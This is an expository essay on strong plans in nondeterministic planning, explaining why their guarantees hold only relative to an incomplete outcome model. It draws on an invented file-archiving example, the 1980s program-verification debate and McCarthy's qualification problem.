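# Planning guarantees that hold only relative to an incomplete outcome model

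## What does a strong plan guarantee?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance what an agent should do to reach a goal. The agent may be a robot, a harbour's container system or a program that manages files. A designer describes the agent's surroundings and possible actions, and a program called a planner searches this description for a plan. In the simplest version, every action has one result, and a plan is a fixed sequence of steps. Many real actions have more than one possible result. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) gives the example of a robot that tries to pick up an object and fails because the object slips out of its hand.

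The designer can list several possible results for one action. The planner then looks for a plan that reaches the goal under all of them. Finding one in effect proves that the agent will reach the goal whichever of the listed results occurs. If the designer left out a possible result, the proof is still valid, but the agent may fail when that result occurs.

### States, actions and the outcome model

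A *state* describes the situation fully in the variables the designer chose, such as the position of a container or the free space on a disk. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The *outcome model* $R$ is the designer's list of the states that may follow each action, where $R(s,a)$ is the set of states that may follow when the agent does action $a$ in state $s$. If this set is empty, $a$ is not applicable in $s$. An action with more than one state in its set is *nondeterministic*.

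The list of possible outcomes carries no probabilities. *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), defends this partly because designers often lack the statistics to assign them, and partly for safety, since a plan has to deal with a failure of an aircraft's power supply even though one is improbable. A strong plan must therefore handle a listed one-in-a-million fault just as it handles the ordinary result, but its guarantee does not cover a common fault that is missing from the list.

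The *goal* is a set of states, and a *policy* $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. The agent observes the current state, takes the assigned action, and repeats. It must be able to see which outcome occurred, so the literature calls this setting fully observable nondeterministic planning, or FOND. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. For example, an agent that has to deliver a document reaches a dead end if the only copy is lost.

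### Weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans

Planners distinguish three kinds of plan by how much each one promises:

- A *weak plan* reaches the goal under at least one combination of listed outcomes.
- A *strong plan* reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps under every combination of listed outcomes.
- A *strong-cyclic plan* may retry, and reaches the goal provided no listed outcome is withheld for ever.

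Ghallab and colleagues illustrate weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans with a model of a harbour, where a container comes off a ship, waits in one of two parking areas or in a transit area, and leaves through one of two gates. The agent cannot predict which areas will have room. A policy with instructions only for the ship, the quay and the first parking area is a weak plan, because it has no instruction for a container that lands in the second parking area. If either gate counts as the goal, there is a strong plan, which has an instruction for every position the container can reach and takes at most five steps. If only the second gate counts, no strong plan exists, because the container may come out at the first gate every time. There is still a strong-cyclic plan, which sends a misdirected container back to the quay and starts again.

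The guarantee for strong-cyclic plans depends on a substantial assumption about the world, which planners call fairness. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), fairness means that an action applied infinitely often produces each of its possible effects infinitely often. Ghallab and colleagues illustrate what this excludes with an unreliable power button. Pressing it repeatedly will eventually turn the device on, unless the button is broken, in which case the agent can press it forever without success. A strong plan needs no fairness assumption. It works even if the worst listed outcome occurs at every step, so Pistore and Vardi describe it as a plan that wins against a "hostile" player who picks the outcomes.

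According to *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), an application of planning to business software, weak plans first appeared in a 1997 paper by Cimatti, Giunchiglia, Giunchiglia and Traverso. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, 1998) introduced strong plans and an automatic procedure for finding them. The procedure uses techniques from model checking, which engineers use to verify hardware and software by exploring all the states a system can reach. The same three researchers added strong-cyclic plans that year in *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*. In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues formally defined all three kinds of plan, proved their algorithms correct and complete, and built them into a planner called MBP.

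### An agent that archives a file

This invented example has four states. An agent must move a report to an archive but does not know whether the archive's disk has free space. The agent has two actions, *move* and *purge*.

In the initial state, *move* has two listed outcomes. Either the report moves to the archive, or the agent finds that the disk is full and the report stays where it was. *Purge* deletes old temporary files from the archive's disk. In the model, the agent can use it only after finding the disk full, and its only listed outcome is a disk with free space. Once the agent knows there is space, the only listed outcome of *move* is success.

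The disk either has room or does not before the agent tries anything, so the outcome is not random. Ghallab and colleagues suggest the same treatment for such cases, where a result depends on something the agent does not know. They say it is sometimes useful to list the possibilities as if the action itself could go either way, and they compare this with treating a random number generator as random although it is deterministic.

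### Working backwards from the goal

A planner finds a strong plan by starting at the goal and collecting the states from which success is certain. Call the goal states $T_0$. At each round the planner adds every state that has some applicable action whose listed outcomes all lie among the states already collected:

$$T_{i+1} = T_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for some } a,\ R(s,a) \neq \emptyset \text{ and } R(s,a) \subseteq T_i \,\}$$

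For each new state, the planner also records in the policy the action that qualified it. It stops when it has covered the start or when a round adds no new states. $R(s,a)$ must not be empty. Otherwise an action that the agent cannot perform would qualify, because "all its outcomes are solved" is true of an action with no outcomes.

In the archive example, $T_0$ contains only the goal, "archived". The first round adds "space free", because the only listed outcome of *move* there is "archived". It does not add the start, because the listed outcomes of *move* from the start are "archived" and "disk full", and "disk full" is not yet solved. The second round adds "disk full", because *purge* leads from there to "space free". Both outcomes of *move* from the start are now solved, so the third round adds the start. A search for a weak plan would have accepted the start in the first round, since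 it requires only one listed outcome to be solved.

The round in which a state enters is its worst-case distance from the goal. For goal states $d(s) = 0$, and for every other solved state

$$d(s) = 1 + \max_{s' \in R(s,\pi(s))} d(s')$$

The maximum makes the distance a worst case: the planner counts on the listed outcome that leaves the most work still to do.

| State | Action in the plan | Listed outcomes | Distance |
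|---|---|---|---|
| Archived | none (goal) | none | 0 |
| Space free | move | archived | 1 |
| Disk full | purge | space free | 2 |
| Start | move | archived, or disk full | 1 + max(0, 2) = 3 |

The resulting plan is to try *move* and, if the disk turns out to be full, to *purge* and then *move* again. The plan ends once the report is in the archive.

Where a state has several applicable actions, the planner chooses the one with the smallest worst-case cost. Ghallab and colleagues write this as a minimum over actions of the action's cost plus the maximum over its outcomes, which becomes the formula above when every action has a cost of one step. The choice would matter here if the model allowed *purge* from the start. Purging first and then moving would archive the report in at most two steps, so the planner would choose that plan, even though it would delete files that might not have been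 in the way.

The proof also uses these distances. If a state has distance $k$, every listed outcome of the action chosen there has distance $k-1$ or less. Each step that stays within the model therefore reduces the distance by at least one, and after at most $k$ steps it is zero. The agent never visits a state twice, so the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, as Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) point out in their lectures, *Principles of AI Planning*. The archive example has four states, so its plan takes at most three steps.

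Their example of a problem with no strong plan is breaking a coconut. Each blow may break the coconut or leave it intact, so the distance $d$ from the intact state to the goal would have to satisfy $d = 1 + \max(0, d)$. No finite number does, so the backward search never adds the intact state.

If the search ends without reaching the start, no strong plan exists for that model. If it succeeds, the plan has the fewest steps in the worst case. Jensen and Veloso (2011), in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, attribute this property to the round-by-round order of the search. The practical difficulty is the number of states. A model with $n$ yes-or-no variables has $2^n$ of them, and strong planning is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the description. Much of the later work aims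 to make planning faster. MBP and Jensen and Veloso's planner UMOP store whole sets of states as compact logical formulas. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) turns the distance rule into a constraint for a general-purpose logic solver: a state is within $j+1$ steps of the goal exactly when all its successors are within $j$. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, keep only the minimal solved states, those that would no longer count as solved if any one of their true facts were false. This is enough because, in their kind of model, making more facts true in a solved state always gives another solved state. A strong plan from any of these planners carries the same guarantee.

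### What "for all" ranges over

The guarantee for the archive is that, for every sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ that begins at the start and in which each $s_{t+1}$ belongs to $R(s_t, \pi(s_t))$ until the agent reaches the goal, some $s_t$ with $t \le 3$ is "archived".

Only two sequences meet that description. In one, the first *move* succeeds. In the other, the first *move* reveals that the disk is full, so the agent purges and moves again. "For all outcomes" covers only these two sequences here, not everything that could happen to a file on its way to an archive.

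The formal definitions have this restriction built in. Aminof and colleagues define an environment as a function that picks one of the effects listed for an action each time the agent performs it, and they call a policy strong when it reaches the goal in every environment. Even an adversarial environment can therefore produce only listed effects. For the archiving agent, the worst of these is a full disk. The model contains no transition in which the connection drops partway through a move and leaves a truncated report, or in which another program fills the disk between the purge and the second move (an exogenous event, meaning a change not caused by the agent's own action).

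Editing the list of outcomes changes the guarantee even if nothing changes on the disk. If the designer forgets that the disk might be full and lists success as the only outcome of the first *move*, the planner returns the plan "move" with a distance of 1, and its proof is as valid as before. If the designer instead restores the "disk full" outcome and adds that a purge may free nothing, the distance of "disk full" has no finite value, as with the coconut, and the planner reports that no strong plan exists. The three-step policy is then only strong-cyclic. The least complete of these lists gives the strongest guarantee. In general, removing an outcome from a list, as long as at least one remains, can never lengthen the worst case or turn a strong plan into a weaker one.

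Designers sometimes leave outcomes out of a model on purpose. *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models* (2016), a textbook chapter, treats whether to model an action's failures as a design choice. According to the chapter, it makes sense in many cases to model only the normal course of events, watch for failures during execution and plan again when one occurs. This is a reasonable way to build a system, but a proof about such a model applies only to executions in which none of the omitted failures occurs.

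The people who build these planners acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model. Jensen and Veloso note that methods that do all their planning before execution "rely on a complete model of the world's uncertainty". The backward search cannot determine when a guarantee from an incomplete model still holds for the real system, because it examines only $R$. Ghallab and colleagues warn that "no model is perfect", and that an agent following a policy cannot be sure that each action will be applicable when its turn comes, or that it will lead to one of the predicted states.

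## When does a guarantee proved in the model hold in the world?

A strong plan works in the world as it does in the model if the agent can perform each action in the plan and each action leads to a state the model lists as one of that action's outcomes.

### The transfer condition

A real state $w$, with all its detail, has a description $\alpha(w)$ in the model's variables. Many real states share the same description. For example, "disk full" describes both a disk full of videos and a disk full of logs, because the model has no variable for what is on the disk.

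Suppose the agent begins in a real state whose description is the model's start, and reads $\alpha(w)$ correctly at every step. The guarantee carries over if two conditions hold at every real state $w$, short of the goal, that the agent can reach by following the policy $\pi$:

1. The agent can really execute the action $\pi(\alpha(w))$, and the action comes to an end.
2. Every real state $w'$ that may come next satisfies $\alpha(w') \in R(\alpha(w), \pi(\alpha(w)))$.

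"May come next" means anything the agent might find when it looks again, including changes that other people or programs made in the meantime.

The proof reuses the distances from the backward search. The start has a finite distance $k$, because the plan is strong. Take any real state along the way whose description has a distance greater than zero. By condition 1, the agent's action takes place and some state follows. By condition 2, the description of that state is one of the listed outcomes, and every listed outcome of the policy's action is at least one step closer to the goal. So at each real step

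$$d(\alpha(w')) \le d(\alpha(w)) - 1$$

The real agent therefore reaches the goal within $k$ steps, just as in the model. For the archive, that is at most three.

The model only has to be right about the entries the plan relies on. If it also included a *rename* action and described it wrongly, the archive plan would be unaffected, since the agent never renames anything. But the planner chooses which entries the plan relies on, and it prefers actions with a short worst case. Suppose the agent could also *squeeze* the report onto a full disk, and the designer lists success as the only outcome, forgetting that squeezing sometimes corrupts the report beyond repair. Because of that omission, *squeeze* has a distance of 1 from "disk full", while *purge* has a distance of 2, so the planner chooses *squeeze*.

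One such entry makes the guarantee false, even if every other list in the model is perfect. The guarantee covers all runs, and some real run now ends with a ruined report and no way to recover it.

Outcomes that the model includes but that never occur in the world don't invalidate the guarantee. If the archive's disk never fills up, the plan still works, and the agent never needs the instruction to purge. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is a *sound over-approximation*. The transfer condition requires this only for the actions the policy takes in the states it can reach.

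Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior*, rank planning models by the same relation. A less idealised model permits every execution that a more idealised one permits, and possibly others. They prove that the only difference that matters between the two is that some actions have fewer outcomes in the more idealised model. A strong plan for the less idealised model therefore also works in the more idealised one. Under the transfer condition, the real system is one more model in this ranking, more idealised than the designer's.

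### Omissions inside and outside the vocabulary

Suppose the model in the archive example has three variables: whether the complete report is in its original place, whether a complete report is in the archive, and what the agent knows about the disk (nothing, that it is full, or that it has space). These variables are the model's *vocabulary*.

Now the connection drops halfway through the first *move*. If the program deletes each part of the report as soon as it has sent it, neither place holds a complete report. The three variables can describe this state, but no list includes it, the policy has no action for it, and it is a dead end.

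If the program deletes the original only after checking the copy, the report is still where it was and the agent has learned nothing about the disk, so it is back in the model's initial state. The model also omits this outcome, since it lists only "archived" and "disk full" for the first *move*. But the policy has an action for the initial state, so the agent tries again and may well succeed. The three-step bound no longer holds, and if the connection always dropped, the agent would retry for ever. The transfer condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and when it is violated, the agent may only need extra steps or may lose the report.

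An overwritten file is a different kind of omission. Suppose the archive already holds last year's report under the same name, so *move* replaces it and the old report is lost. The complete new report is now in the archive, so the new state is described as "archived", which is on the list. Both conditions are met, the distance falls to zero, and the goal guarantee still holds despite the loss.

The designer cannot repair this by adding an outcome, because an outcome is a combination of values of the three variables, and none of them concerns other files. The real states in which the old report survives and in which it is lost therefore have the same description. The designer also cannot require that no other file is lost without first adding a variable. An agent that compares what it observes with the lists could notice the dropped connection, but not the overwritten file.

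Both kinds of omission occur at traffic lights. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, recalls a tractor that was only halfway across a junction when the cross-light turned green. The designers had considered crossing times but set them too short for such a slow vehicle. The signals also fail to detect cyclists, because they rely on metal detectors under the road and a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger them. The controller therefore receives the same input whether a cyclist is waiting or the road is empty.

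### The price of caution

A designer worried about omissions can add outcomes to the model. Each addition makes condition 2 easier to meet. It also makes the planner's test, $R(s,a) \subseteq T_i$, harder to pass, so adding outcomes can remove a strong plan but never create one.

Even the mild form of the dropped connection rules out the archive plan. If the designer adds "back at the start" to the outcomes of the first *move*, the start has no finite distance, for the same reason that the intact coconut has none. Only a strong-cyclic plan remains, and it assumes that the connection will not drop every time.

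In the extreme case, the designer says that an action "may lead anywhere", so $R(s,a)$ contains every state in the model. The planner could then use the action in $s$ only after solving every state, including $s$ itself, so the action never helps to solve anything. If every action may lead anywhere, the model satisfies condition 2 in any world, but it has no strong plan for any goal that the agent has not already reached.

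Ciolek and colleagues show the trade in a less extreme form, with a robot in a corridor whose shape and hardware the designer does not fully know. In their most idealised model, every movement succeeds, and the goal is for the robot to reach the far cell unscratched. The next model allows scratches, so the goal is only to arrive in working order. In the least idealised model, walking may scratch the robot without moving it forward and running may break it, so the designer drops the goal of reaching the far cell and requires only that the robot be at its base for servicing.

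Designers may be tempted to shorten the list of outcomes, because a more complete list may leave them with no plan at all. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn of a similar problem in a neighbouring field, where software derives a controller from a specification. Designers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, not because they describe the environment accurately. In one example, a controller has to grant two devices access to a shared channel that a third party can lock. The designer makes the specification achievable by assuming that nobody ever locks the channel. Once somebody does, the proof no longer covers the controller's behaviour, and the controller may do anything.

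Assumptions can also be so strict that no real machine satisfies them, in which case the proof is valid but nobody can ever use the system it covers. Platzer's lecture slides on computer-controlled physical systems, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, describe such assumptions as "too picky to turn on".

### How the risk grows with the length of a plan

Most models are neither perfect nor useless. Suppose that each step has a 0.1% chance of producing an unlisted outcome, independently of the other steps. The probability that a run of 200 steps stays inside the model throughout is

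$$(1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.82$$

About 18 runs in 100 include an outcome the model doesn't list. A three-step plan like the archive's would avoid unlisted outcomes 99.7% of the time, while a run of about 700 steps has an even chance of including one. For a 200-step run to avoid them with 99% probability, the designer would have to reduce their rate to about one in 20,000 steps.

If the agent can execute its actions, its chance of success is at least 0.82. Every run that stays inside the model reaches the goal, and some runs that leave the model will recover, as when the agent finds its report still in place after the connection drops.

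Independence is a strong assumption, because faults often share a cause. If one archive in a thousand drops every connection and the rest never drop any, the rate per step is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of runs stay inside the model and the rest fail repeatedly. Without independence, the 0.1% rate implies only that the probability of staying inside the model for 200 steps is at least 0.80, since the chance of at least one fault cannot exceed the sum of the 200 separate chances.

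### The same gap in proofs about computer programs

Computer scientists argued over this gap in the 1980s when debating *program verification*, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A similar argument is now taking place about AI systems that their designers call provably safe.

Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, opens his paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The rising Moon was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. According to Smith, proving the system's program correct would probably have made no difference. The program did not fail in terms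 of its model, but the model left out the rising Moon, and a specification written in the same terms would have left it out too.

Smith says that mathematics can deal with the relation between a program and its model, but that there is no theory of the relation between the model and the world. A proof of correctness concerns only the first relation, so he proposes calling what it establishes "relative consistency". He objects to simulation for the same reason, since a simulator is built from a model and running a program in it cannot reveal what the model leaves out. A simulator built from $R$ will therefore confirm any strong plan for $R$, however many outcomes $R$ omits. Smith still thinks the proofs are worth having, largely because attempting one forces people to spell out their model and often exposes mistakes in it.

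Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, turned the distinction into a working method, in a 1995 conference keynote and elsewhere. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three statements. The *requirement*, $Q$, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The *specification*, $S$, says how the machine must behave at the points where it touches the world. The *environment assertions*, $E$, say what is true of the world whatever the machine does. A developer has to show that the requirement follows from the other two:

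$$E, S \vdash Q$$

In planning, $S$ is the policy, $Q$ is the goal, and $E$ is the claim that the world keeps to the outcome model.

Jackson's example is a lift. The machine can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a car whose motor has just stopped rises another 8 inches. A program that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lengthens the stopping distance to 12 inches, the program still meets its specification exactly, but the car stops nearly four inches too high. Jackson thinks this weakness is unavoidable. Engineers have built computers so that the manual describes them reliably, but nobody has done this for the rest of the world, where any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

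*From Worlds to Machines*, Van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, gives an example in which the problem lies in the vocabulary. A car's controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, because that normally happens when the driver wants to start moving. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioner comes on. The controller measures engine speed but not the driver's intention, so it cannot distinguish the two situations. Van Lamsweerde concludes that handbrake designers also have to study the air conditioning, although the two seem unrelated.

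The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure. He argued that a program running on a machine is a causal system, so people can learn what it will do only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

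Ten computer scientists, including the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, replied with an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of attacking a position that nobody held, since the research literature was careful about the limits of proofs. More than twenty years later, Leveson wrote in a column, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had made nearly the same point in 1985.

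Other replies dealt with the argument itself. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports two. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young answered that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that anyone who rejects such descriptions must also reject physical science. John Dobson and Brian Randell criticised both sides. They thought that verifiers had oversold their work, and that a proof shows only that a program is free of certain kinds of error. Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list message headed *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that no program can be verified, but the specification in his example requires nothing of the program, so the proof is as uninformative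 as a planning model in which every action may lead to any outcome.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us stop testing altogether. Some people did think so. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, also rejected Fetzer's conclusion, but his *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) gives the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on individual cases. Fetzer's target was Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. When Barwise quoted this sentence, the mathematician Richard Dudley complained that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the words did not settle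 the matter, because "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. He said that Fetzer was right in the first sense, and that in the second the proof was possible but only as useful as the model was accurate.

The two sides disagreed less about the logic than their tone suggested. In a later online exchange, Fetzer said he had always accepted that program verification could be a branch of applied mathematics. McCarthy used the same phrase, and illustrated it with a program that directs aircraft as they land. Whether the program gives the right instructions for its inputs is a purely mathematical question, but a safe landing also requires working sensors and radios, pilots who follow instructions, sound aircraft and no aircraft operating outside the system. Someone could prove that the landings are safe within a mathematical theory of all these things,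 and the proof would be as reliable as that theory.

How good a model can be depends on its subject. Barwise considered the available models of computers "in above average shape" and thought Fetzer too pessimistic about proofs that rest on them. He was much less confident about models of a computer's users and surroundings, because situations that the designers did not anticipate often do not fit the model at all. He called modelling the computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. His doubts apply to planners' outcome models, which mostly describe the surroundings.

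## Why can the designer not list every way an action can go wrong?

In 1977 John McCarthy argued that no list of the ways an action can go wrong could be complete, because the success of even an ordinary action depends on more conditions than anyone can write down. He named this difficulty the *qualification problem*.

### The boat and the potato

McCarthy's *Circumscription* uses the example of crossing a river by boat. A rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy points out that a designer can keep adding conditions like these until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

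McCarthy imagines giving someone the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which six people must cross a river in a boat for two without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The solver suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, because nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. Shown the standard solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy could answer each objection by adding a sentence to the puzzle, but the solver would always find another. Similarly, after adding the full disk and the dropped connection, the archive's designer still has to think of expired passwords, locked files and power cuts.

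McCarthy also came up with the standard example of the problem, a car that will not start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and David Smith (not the Smith who wrote *The Limits of Correctness*) credit him with the example in *Reasoning About Action II* and find three difficulties in it. The designer's language may have no way to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and the agent may not have time to check them all before every action. Ginsberg and Smith set aside the limits of the language, which hid the overwritten file in the archive example, and work on the other two difficulties.

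Checking can fail even for a condition that the designer thought of. Thielscher observes in *The Qualification Problem* that after a driver inspects the tailpipe, somebody could block it while the driver walks to the door and sits down. If "no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition, the agent would have to establish it before concluding that the car will start, so it could hardly ever plan to drive anywhere.

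Leaving out all the unlikely conditions is unsafe too. An agent whose model has no connection between potatoes and engines will plan to start the car even after watching somebody push a potato into the tailpipe. The omission also creates a logical problem. Suppose a robot's rule is that it can move a toy block whenever nothing is on top of the block or its destination. If the robot fails to move a clear block to a clear destination because the block is stuck to the table, the observation contradicts the rule, and nothing in the model can explain the failure.

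### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's remedy is to put a catch-all condition in the rule and let the agent assume that it holds unless there is evidence against it. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, bases most of the examples on this idea of keeping abnormality to a minimum. In a slightly simplified form of Thielscher's rule for the robot, moving block $u$ onto block $w$ is possible exactly when

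$$\text{Clear}(u) \wedge \text{Clear}(w) \wedge \neg Ab(\text{movable } u) \wedge \neg Ab(\text{gripper})$$

$Ab$ stands for "something is abnormal about". The designer doesn't have to list everything that could make a block immovable or break a gripper. The designer puts known causes into separate rules, such as "if glue holds $u$ to the table, then $Ab(\text{movable } u)$", and can add more later without changing the main rule.

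The agent also needs a way to conclude that nothing is abnormal, and McCarthy's *circumscription* provides one. An agent that circumscribes a property concludes that the only things with that property are those that must have it, given the facts. For example, if the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, an agent that circumscribes "block" concludes that there are no other blocks.

Applying this to abnormality means comparing all the complete scenarios that fit the facts. Logicians call each of these scenarios a model, in a different sense from "outcome model". A scenario is *minimal* if no other scenario that fits the facts leaves out any of its abnormalities without adding new ones. The agent accepts a statement if it is true in every minimal scenario. Suppose the robot knows only that blocks A and B are clear and that A is on the table. The minimal scenarios contain no abnormality, so the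 robot concludes that it can move A onto B. If it learns that A is glued down, every scenario contains an abnormality, and the robot no longer draws that conclusion.

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Reasoning that lacks this property is *non-monotonic*. McCarthy (2001), in *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles*, illustrates such reasoning with a traveller who has a ticket from Glasgow to Moscow via London. He uses circumscription to conclude that taking the two flights gets the traveller to Moscow. When he adds that the traveller loses the ticket in London, without changing the earlier premises, this conclusion no longer follows, but a plan that includes buying another ticket succeeds. He called the note tentative because he had heard that its formalism contained an error.

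McCarthy also considered whether probabilities could replace this kind of reasoning, for example by assigning sea monsters a very low probability. He replied that people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of sea monsters, so they usually have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Likewise, a designer cannot assign a probability to an outcome they have never thought of.

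### A robot that cannot rely on any action

Plain minimization of abnormalities goes wrong when one action can make another impossible. Thielscher credits Vladimir Lifschitz with discovering this in 1987 and illustrates it with a robot called Robbie. Blocks A and B are clear, A is on the table, and Robbie has some glue. Robbie can move A onto B or glue A to the table. Gluing requires a movable block, a working gripper and usable glue. It makes the block immovable, which counts as an abnormality.

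Circumscription does not support the conclusions that Robbie can move A at the start, that it can instead glue A at the start, or that it cannot move A after gluing it, though common sense suggests all three. The rules cover what would happen if Robbie used the glue, even if it never does, so every scenario contains at least one abnormality. Either the gluing would work and leave A immovable, or something would prevent the gluing. A scenario can have just one abnormality in four ways, and the table shows one minimal scenario for each.

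| The only abnormality | Move A at the start | Glue A at the start | Move A after trying to glue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable after the gluing | possible | possible | impossible |
| A is immovable at the start | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The gripper is broken at the start | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The glue is unusable at the start | possible | impossible | possible |

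The designer had only the scenario in the top row in mind. The other three are *anomalous models*, in which something is broken only because this avoids an abnormality later. All four are minimal, because each has one abnormality and no two have the same one. Robbie may accept only what is true in all four, and each of the three actions is impossible in at least one, so Thielscher describes the robot as "paralyzed".

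Thielscher's repair depends on whether an abnormality has a cause. Only the abnormality in the top row does, since gluing a block makes it immovable. Thielscher therefore treats an abnormality as a fact that actions can change, like the position of a block. The robot assumes that nothing is abnormal at the start and that no outside cause creates an abnormality later, but it does not assume away abnormalities that its own actions cause.

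In the example, both assumptions can hold together. Nothing is wrong at the start, so the gluing works. The glue then makes A immovable, and A stays immovable until something frees it. Each anomalous scenario requires an abnormality at the start that the facts don't support, so the robot rejects it. Thielscher proves that exactly one set of conclusions remains, and it contains the three that common sense suggests.

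Other researchers have formalized the problem differently. *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (Lifschitz, 1987) had already proposed describing causal connections directly and using only simple forms of circumscription. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) uses nested abnormality theories, which are also based on circumscription, and combines the result with a solution to the *frame problem*, the difficulty of describing everything an action leaves unchanged. *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* (Kvarnström and Doherty, 2000) uses a logic with explicit time, in which some facts return to a default value as soon as nothing is changing them. Kvarnström and Doherty think there is probably no single best solution, because predicting what a plan will do and explaining why it failed may require different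 ones.

These methods make exceptions easier to write down, but checking them can still take a lot of computation. Thielscher concedes that a standard theorem prover must check and rule out every abnormality the designer has described before it can justify assuming that all is normal.

### Strong qualifications, weak qualifications and accidents

Thielscher distinguishes three ways for an action to fail, and each corresponds to a different defect in an outcome model.

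A *strong qualification* makes the action impossible, as when glue holds a block to the table. In the archive example, the agent might lack permission to write to the archive's disk and so be unable to perform *move*. The outcome model is then missing a precondition, because it lists outcomes for *move* in a state where the action should not be applicable.

With a *weak qualification*, the agent can perform the action, but the effects are not the usual ones, and the model is missing an outcome. Thielscher's example is a slippery block that slides out of the gripper and lands on the table. For the archive, a connection could always cut off large files and leave a truncated report.

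An *accident* is a failure that departs from the model and does not normally recur, such as dropping a block that isn't slippery. The same action would probably work on the next attempt, so retrying, as a strong-cyclic plan does, is a good policy if the accident left the report where it was. Retrying is useless against a lasting obstacle such as a missing permission. An accident can still do permanent damage, as when the dropped connection destroyed the only copy of the report.

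### Indirect effects

Designers also overlook the indirect effects of actions, even successful ones. The difficulty of describing them all is called the *ramification problem*. Ginsberg and Smith give the example of a room with two air ducts in the floor. If a plant already covers one duct, putting a chest on the other makes the room stuffy. Moving a bookcase also moves everything on its shelves and may hide a picture. Ginsberg and Smith say that the number of possible indirect effects grows exponentially with the complexity of the setting, so listing them action by action soon becomes impractical.

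Thielscher instead writes general causal rules, such as "putting a block on another makes the lower one no longer clear". A program starts from an action's direct effects and applies these rules one after another until nothing more changes. The designer doesn't have to repeat each indirect effect for every action, but still has to know the rules. If *purge* deletes temporary files that another program is using, and no rule connects those files with that program, the outcome model will not include that program's crash.

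Ginsberg and Smith also use general rules to find obstacles. Their method computes the result of an action and treats the action as blocked if the result breaks a rule. For instance, a robot cannot move a block to an occupied place, because two blocks cannot be in the same place at once. Kvarnström and Doherty describe a similar approach by Fangzhen Lin and Ray Reiter, who turn such conflicts into explicit preconditions before planning begins.

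This is a narrower reading of the qualification problem than McCarthy's. Thielscher argues that a correct plan must prove these derived preconditions, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions an agent may assume without proof. Kvarnström and Doherty also criticise one of Lin and Reiter's examples, in which an emperor allows at most one yellow block. The formalism treats painting a second block yellow as impossible, but in reality the robot would succeed in painting it and would break the emperor's rule.

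A general rule also leaves open whether an obstacle stops an action or is removed by it. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, but a potato in the exhaust might either stop the engine or get blown out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato would surely not keep a space shuttle on the ground. Their method therefore requires the designer to specify which rules can block each action.

### Would a "failure" outcome be enough?

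In nondeterministic planning, the designer must still describe the result of a failure, even if a single outcome, "the action fails", is added to every list instead of the potato, the glue and the sea monster. An outcome is a state, so the designer must decide where the report is after a failed *move*, whether it is complete, and what the agent now knows about the disk.

The designer cannot answer such questions for many failures. Ginsberg and Smith consider a robot that pushes a block towards an occupied place. The block may stop, push the other block aside or damage it. Predicting which will happen requires a more detailed model, perhaps one that includes forces and accelerations, and that model can also have omissions.

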